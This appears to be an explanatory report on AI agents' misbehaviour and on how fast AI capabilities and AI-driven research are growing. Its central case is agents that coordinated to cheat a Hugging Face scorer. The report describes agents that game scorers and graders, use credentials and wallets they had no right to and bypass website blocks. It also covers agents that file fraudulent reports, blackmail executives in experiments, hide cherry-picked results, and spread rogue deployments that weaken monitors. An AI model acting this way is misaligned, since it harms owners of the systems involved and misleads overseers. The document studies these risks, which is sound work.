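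There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One described an agent submitting malicious code with a harmless-sounding label but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

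The message count and the attack are better supported than the percentages for motives. The count comes from a copy of the board, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI confirm the attack. The percentages come from AI classifications that the investigators had no time to check carefully.

### A step towards takeover, or a task taken too far?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" relative to earlier cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Six months earlier, a typical published case involved one agent editing a test so that its code would pass, whereas in July over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any single agent's run.

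Cotra is concerned about how quickly the behaviour is changing. Another jump as large as the last in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge or control. In late August 2026, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. Agents in a rogue deployment could bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, these agents could end up controlling how it builds later models.

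The other reading is that the agents were far too persistent at a task and had no aims beyond it. OpenAI's explanation fits this fairly well. Its agents rarely gave up, even when success looked impossible, and training had made cheating more likely. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced it. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

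Persistence explains how the attack began, since the agents' largest projects all led back to the scorer. It explains less well why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn. Those agents were no longer doing the task OpenAI had set them. Other agents were gathering access and credentials because these might somehow be useful to the group.

Yet simple power-seeking doesn't explain the sacrifices either. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will usually try to stay in operation, but these agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. Their behaviour makes more sense if they were trying to advance a shared project, which could benefit from the loss of a member. In that case, one agent's willingness to be shut down would be weak evidence that the whole group could be stopped.

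In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi describes other OpenAI models getting around restrictions to finish their work as an early form of instrumental convergence. This suggests a way to narrow the gap between the two readings, since an ordinary task can be reason enough for such behavior, as with the coffee-fetching robot. That seems right, and it means that "only" being over-persistent is not very reassuring. But passing a test is a closed-ended goal, so an agent that has passed has no further use for Hugging Face's servers.

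Cotra's "50%" is a judgement about behaviour that can't be checked against any scale. In terms of the five-step argument for takeover, the agents had an aim that their developers did not intend, planned towards it for days and gained access to other people's computers. They made little attempt at the fourth step, hiding their actions from people until it is too late to stop them. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. METR's investigation can't settle this, because it did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

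### Other incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also set up their own means of communication outside the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. Days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had found the agents' activity on at least 12 other sites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, citing Reuters, puts the number of additional sites at ten and compares the agents' activity there to spam rather than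 hacking.

OpenAI then set rules for disclosing such behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with the first six reports on 16 September. By mid-October there were 19 reports, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or report them.

In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a government website blocked an internal model's first request, and the model got around the block to download 24 years of hospital bed data. It continued even though its written reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were ethical. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something it needed to finish a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because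 anyone could steal them.

Both cases look like the Hugging Face attack on a smaller scale. Each model met an obstacle in its task, noticed that the way around it might be wrong, and went ahead. The hospital case also shows how training might encourage this. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging how the model had obtained the data. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has argued that this is probably how the Hugging Face agents learned to cheat. If a scoring program doesn't detect a successful cheat, it rewards it, and the model becomes more likely to cheat that way again.

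In the latest of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, an AI model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosures reveal little about whether its models are worse than other companies' models. Anthropic reported similar breaches of its own after the Hugging Face attack, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. A listing dated 30 July 2026 in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's live systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. As at OpenAI, the model was taking a hacking test when it reached a target outside the test.

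METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It contained 44 cases before the Hugging Face attack became public. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled the systems monitoring them or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

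The cases came from three places:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 |
| Public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's large share probably reflects its reporting more than its models' behavior. METR could include only incidents that someone had described in enough detail, and Anthropic had published many such descriptions. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 cases involved one model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR also picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found over 100 solutions it considered cheating. The collection therefore can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents misbehave most.

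METR's review of publicly documented incidents shows that AI systems also misbehave outside hacking tests. METR believes that most of the incidents happened during real use, and it left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, did part of the severity scoring, and many of the public descriptions were short.

### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

The causes of incidents like these are uncertain because nobody can rerun them with one condition changed. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) ran this kind of test in a simulated company. It gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and control of an email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In the main comparison, the company's plans also conflicted with the model's goal.

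In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, none of the models resorted to blackmail, so they were reacting to the situation rather than blackmailing anyone whose secrets they came across. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

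These rates don't predict how models will behave in everyday use, because the researchers had put the secret in plain view and closed off most of the harmless ways of avoiding replacement. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion changed its behaviour, since the model might mention a test for other reasons. At the time, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models tested are now several generations old.

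The blackmail experiment shows what models might do to protect a goal or their own position, but not how training gives them unwanted aims. A newer experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), comes closer to showing that. A model's grader normally rewards roughly what its users want, so good behaviour doesn't reveal which of them the model is trying to please. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour while its users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in the run favoured the grader more.

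This finding fits what happened in July, when agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer in ways that the people running the test plainly did not want. It is better evidence than the incident that training can cause a preference for high scores, because the researchers compared versions of the same model. But it comes from one run of an older model, and a preference for high scores falls short of a lasting aim that would make a system hide its intentions and wait for a chance to take over.

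### How much damage could these agents have done?

The agents in July could have done more damage than they did. METR describes one that found it could delete or restart Hugging Face's working servers. It did neither, citing "huge ethical risks", but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. Even so, the loss of one company's servers would be well within what ordinary institutions can absorb.

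The agents' competence was uneven. They found previously unknown security flaws, and together they achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have managed, even if it ran for a very long time. But they also spent days working on a check that did not exist, and by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer. Some ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another. Agents in another project confidently but wrongly predicted when their computers would next reset.

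A takeover would also require agents to survive a serious attempt to remove them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of this kind of rogue deployment by agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some incidents in the accompanying collection approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the agents' abilities. The July attack is a reason to revisit that judgement, especially as agents remained active inside OpenAI's network for almost a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. However, OpenAI was slow to notice them and they were mostly unopposed during that week, so the attack doesn't show how well they could resist removal.

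OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since adopted, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the system would have had plenty to find because these agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. METR found that they did not seem interested in manipulating that reasoning, even while they worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions.

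## How fast are capabilities growing, and could AI speed up its own progress?

In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents could not sustain a rogue deployment. How long that remains true depends on how fast their capabilities grow. METR's best-known measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, is now growing about tenfold a year.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a large set. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

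In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR found that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. If the newer rate held, the horizon would pass a working month (about 170 hours) around September 2027.

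A 27-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model may finish such tasks much sooner, so the horizon is not the length of time it works alone.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. Few people will spend days on a test task, so as of January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about four months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder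 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A larger problem is that most of these tasks have answers a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

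Work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements, both at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work about 18 months behind the tests if both horizons grew at METR's current rate. The lag may be getting longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

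### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that puts many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says it covers more than 40. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

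The index is broader than the time horizon, but its units are harder to interpret. Nobody can say in advance what a model with five more points will be able to do, or whether a point gained today adds as much useful ability as a point gained in 2024. Useful ability could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even while the index rises steadily.

A top benchmark score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the leading models scored 65% on average. It gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on this kind of work, including that developers sometimes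 train models specifically for the tests.

Epoch AI has also looked for signs that progress is speeding up, and found them on three measures. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so the finding may not apply to other skills. It is still relevant to whether AI could speed up its own progress, because programming is a large part of AI research.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of AI improving itself in 1959. He thought that once people had built a capable enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He expected little warning, because a machine would probably not be much use until it was near the critical point. But AI systems have been useful for years, and researchers have had time to measure how much they contribute.

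In what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research better still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for what would happen if this compressed years of progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

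They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

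Parts of this loop already operate. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. But each discovery leaves harder ideas to find, so progress accelerates only if the gain in research effort outweighs the growing difficulty.

### When would progress accelerate?

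Shah and colleagues express that contest in an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ege Erdil and colleagues applied to software in 2024:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The efficiency of AI software: how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power |
| t | Time, so that the left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A |
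| I | The amount of research effort |
| λ | How strongly extra effort speeds up progress. At 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed; below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work |
| β | How quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises |
| θ | A constant that sets the overall pace |

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research, so I = c × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

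dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Doubling A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the extra research effort and divides it by 2^β because ideas become harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is greater than 1.

A numerical example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose β is 1, so λ equals r, and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

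| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12.5% longer | 17 months | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2 years 11 months |

Progress continues even at 0.83, but it slows down. At 1.2, the first doubling takes 6 months, the next 5.2, the next 4.5, and so on. Each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. At that point the model diverges, meaning that A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth because the doubling time keeps falling.

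### Why real progress would not diverge

No software can become infinitely efficient, so some assumption in the model must fail before month 46. The most doubtful one is that research consists only of thinking. Shah and colleagues note, following Erdil and colleagues, that AI researchers also have to run experiments, some of which use a lot of computing power. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have most of them waiting to test their ideas. The researchers would also run on those chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

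According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. We don't know whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but developers already make useful predictions from small experiments and could get better at it.

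Training time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.2, the sixth doubling takes three months and every later one takes less. A little under two years in, software would therefore be doubling in efficiency faster than a company could finish one such run. Developers could partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model or finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much those methods would help.

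Tasks that AI can't do would also limit how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the other 10%, the project would take a tenth as long, and making the AI better at its share would not shorten it further. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which automation advances quickly enough to overcome this limit, but say there are no data on which tasks would remain or how much they would matter. Training data could run short too. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, so developers will depend more on material that models generate and check themselves. This works well in programming but less well in fields such as biology, where checking may require a slow laboratory experiment.

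The model is too conservative in one respect, because it holds computing power fixed while companies keep buying more chips. More chips would ease several of these limits, but only as fast as manufacturing and construction allow, which is much slower than software can change.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The evidence does not show whether r is above 1. The 0.83 in the example is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess, where the data are best. Its standard error is 0.15, so a conventional 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, with values on both sides of 1. Their median estimate across four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

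Newer estimates of r are higher. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The worked example with r at 1.2 takes almost three and a half years to reach that pace, so the timing depends a good deal on the exact value of r and the initial pace of progress.

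These estimates may be too high. They come from years when computing power grew quickly alongside research effort. Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold each year. A calculation that credits the resulting progress to researchers alone will overstate what more researchers could do with the same chips. The returns to research may also fall as the easier ideas run out.

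The test of r also assumes that AI already does all the research. Before that point, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch index made research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. At 14 points a year, gains of that size would increase productivity sevenfold every year. A rough calculation in the paper, based on the last two years, puts the actual gains below the threshold but suggests that they are growing as models improve.

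METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how researchers might measure this directly. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That would meet the 15% condition if the two models were no more than about four points apart on the index. But the trial was small and tested a single task with a clear score to improve, and AI tends to speed up people's work on such tasks more than it raises the output of a whole research programme.

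### How much AI research can AI do?

Most evidence about AI's research ability comes from well-defined tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested something closer to the whole research process by asking two models to invent a new method for improving a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips but had no internet access, so it had to come up with the ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results itself.

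OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%, which it apparently achieved by adapting known techniques. Owen's longer report (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, and the summary treats Fable 5's method as no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If people have to recheck everything an AI reports about its research, they lose much of the time it saves.

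Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea can be a bottleneck, not just coming up with it.

This is good evidence that those two models could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up a team that still includes people. The models were also compared with a single human method that was good enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new method fail too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. In both cases the agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. The article also argues that tests with checkable answers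 miss much of what research involves.

AI that does engineering well can still speed up a laboratory considerably if people supply the ideas. This may be happening at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

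Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Publicly available models show a weaker pattern. Mowshowitz accepts that their scores alone could reflect a one-time jump with the release of Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

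### Smooth progress that looks sudden

The worked example shows how the smooth progress that Shah and colleagues assume could still be abrupt in calendar time. With r at 1.2, capability and research effort always double together, so a graph of one against the other has no jumps. But capability doubles once in the first six months and more than seven times between months 37 and 43. A company that tested its models after every doubling would find the same modest step each time. By month 43, however, it would be testing every two weeks, which would leave little time to act on the results.

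The assumption that progress is smooth has fairly good support. When thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one tends to leave the others as bottlenecks. Researchers found a few jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but only after searching widely through the history of technology. Average scores across many AI tests are also reasonably predictable. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another, which made predictions for models trained with ten times as much computing power, was off by up to 20 points.

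Individual skills are less predictable. GPT-3 went from near failure to success on a set of mathematical word problems, although this took a more than tenfold increase in training computation. Some such jumps result from how researchers score the answers. If a problem has ten steps and a model's reliability on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole problem right rises from 11% to 60%. Scoring each step separately makes the improvement look gradual. The jump can still surprise anyone who needs the whole answer, and Shah and colleagues accept that the smoother measures may be easiest to identify in hindsight.

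They are less confident about improvements that arrive after a model's release. If outsiders discovered a much better way of using a model, all its users could gain new abilities at once, and those abilities would not have been tested for safety. A new approach to AI could also break the old trends. Recent data show no change that dramatic. METR's doubling time has fallen by about half since early 2025, which is a large acceleration, but it has taken more than a year.

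### Forecasts of automated AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

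METR's assessment of Anthropic was their main reason for changing. They take it to imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple extrapolations from several kinds of data then give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028:

| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Models' judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
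| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The four estimates also share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. The group's full model of AI progress, limited to the simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was wrong about something important, and selecting the simulations that fit the estimate would not correct an error in the model.

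The group's earlier predictions were somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. They now estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They also rely less on time horizons than before. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon, if any, would show that AI could replace a company's programmers.

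Erdil expects a longer wait, and put the median date for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In published research, Erdil found no clear evidence that r is above 1 and warned that the simple model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If computing power is the main constraint, millions of AI researchers would add much less than their number suggests, and progress would still depend partly on how fast companies can build data centres. Even so, Erdil and colleagues concluded from economic modelling in 2025 that world output could plausibly be growing by more than 30% a year in 2045.

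Experts in surveys predict even later dates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a more recent panel of 205 experts, the median date for human-level AI was 2050, and a quarter expected it by 2039. Both milestones are broader than automating AI research, which could come first because so much of it is digital and easy to measure. Such forecasts can also change quickly. The researchers' combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

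The strongest argument for a date in 2027 is that AI has already sped up research at one leading company without being able to do that research alone. Those who expect a later date can best argue that speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them, and the tests of open-ended research support this. The two sides disagree less about the near-term risk than their central dates suggest, since Erdil, who favors a later date, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

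## Why would fast progress make catastrophe without misuse more likely?

If developers took three years rather than thirty to build a system able to defeat human institutions, they would have far fewer chances to notice and correct an unintended aim. Most of the worry about fast progress starts from there. The system would be just as dangerous either way, and none of the five steps in the argument for AI takeover involves speed.

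### Repairs that finish too late

When testers find a dangerous tendency in a model, its developers have to work out the cause, change the training and confirm that the tendency is gone. Suppose this takes nine months. If time horizons double every seven months, as they did until early 2025, they grow about 2.4-fold in that time (2^(9/7)). If they double every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, they grow about 5.7-fold (2^(9/3.6)).

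Companies keep building new models in the meantime. If developers started work on a remedy when models had a 27-hour horizon, they would finish when the newest models had a horizon of about 66 hours at the slower rate, or 153 hours, nearly a working month, at the faster one. A remedy designed for the first model may not work on the latest. To keep the gap as small as at the slower rate, developers would have to finish in about 4.6 months.

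Nine months is only an illustration, but growth this fast has already happened. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper on them.

Haste can also lead developers to fix problems badly. The quickest fix is to penalise whatever behaviour a monitoring program picks up, but Shah and colleagues caution that this may only teach the model to hide it. A developer with a release due next week may settle for a clean test result instead of looking for the cause.

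Testing is getting harder too. Models now complete so many of METR's older tasks that the results depend more on how researchers analyse the data. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

### Why a time horizon is only a proxy for danger

A model whose horizon grows 5.7-fold does not become 5.7 times as dangerous. METR measures the horizon mostly on software tasks, and the hours are approximate because its human testers know less about each task than someone who does it for a living, and so probably take longer. The measure also leaves out the model's aims, its ability to deceive people, the access people have given it and the strength of the defences against it.

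A 50% success rate also implies different levels of danger for different harmful acts. A system that must complete 20 steps unnoticed has only a 36% chance of success even if it is 95% reliable at each step, but one that attacks thousands of computers and needs to get into only one can fail on almost all of them and still succeed. The horizon also describes one agent working alone, whereas hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Danger could therefore grow by much less or much more than 5.7-fold during a repair.

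### Too few small failures to learn from

Engineers usually learn from small accidents before they face large ones. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general capability, so they think AI developers can likewise test safety methods as models improve and find out which assumptions fail. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think some major problem would very likely surprise everyone.

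Fast progress gives people fewer chances to learn from failed attempts, even without such a jump. Suppose agents begin to resist shutdown clumsily at one horizon and could succeed at ten times that horizon. People would have about 23 months between the two at the older growth rate and 12 at the newer one. A company that released a model every four months would see about six generations resist clumsily in the first case, but only three in the second.

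The Hugging Face attack shows that warnings do occur. But they help only if someone understands them in time, and OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the same behaviour without realising what they meant.

### Oversight that people can't check

A system is harder to supervise when it is more capable than its supervisor, especially if it works faster than people can read. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to use AI for part of the oversight of very capable systems. They also say that if progress accelerated sharply, AI might have to do more of the safety work, because people would have very little time to notice new problems and react.

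This could work if people first established that the AI overseers were trustworthy, for example by testing them on cases that human experts had already worked through slowly. Fast progress leaves less time to do that for each new generation, and the errors compound. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each AI system oversees the training of its successor, and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the aims that developers intended. The chance that five handovers in a row all succeed is then 59%. If more careful checking raised the chance for each handover to 98%, the chance that all five succeed would rise to 90%.

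METR's AI analysts showed a mild form of this problem when they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating.

### Power handed over before there is evidence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Four years ago, Amodei writes, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. Legislatures rarely settle anything that quickly. A company or an army can hand work to AI much sooner than a legislature can agree on rules for it, and may feel that it has to if its rivals already have.

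Evidence of reliability takes time to collect. If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an AI system causes a serious failure on fewer than one day in 10,000, a grid operator would need about 30,000 days of operation without one. A hundred copies could accumulate that record in 300 days, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the new one would have no record.

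Running more copies would help with common faults, but less with faults that appear only during a war or a financial crash, because more copies wouldn't make those events happen sooner. It would not help at all against a system that behaved well until it had a chance to take over, because its record until then would be perfect, like a safe system's.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei brought several of these worries together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack.

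Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he thinks a group of agents with similar misalignment and greater capability could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a group could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He suggests the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

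The forecast will come true only if capability grows enough in that time, the misalignment persists, and the more capable agents can hold the internet against people trying to take it back.

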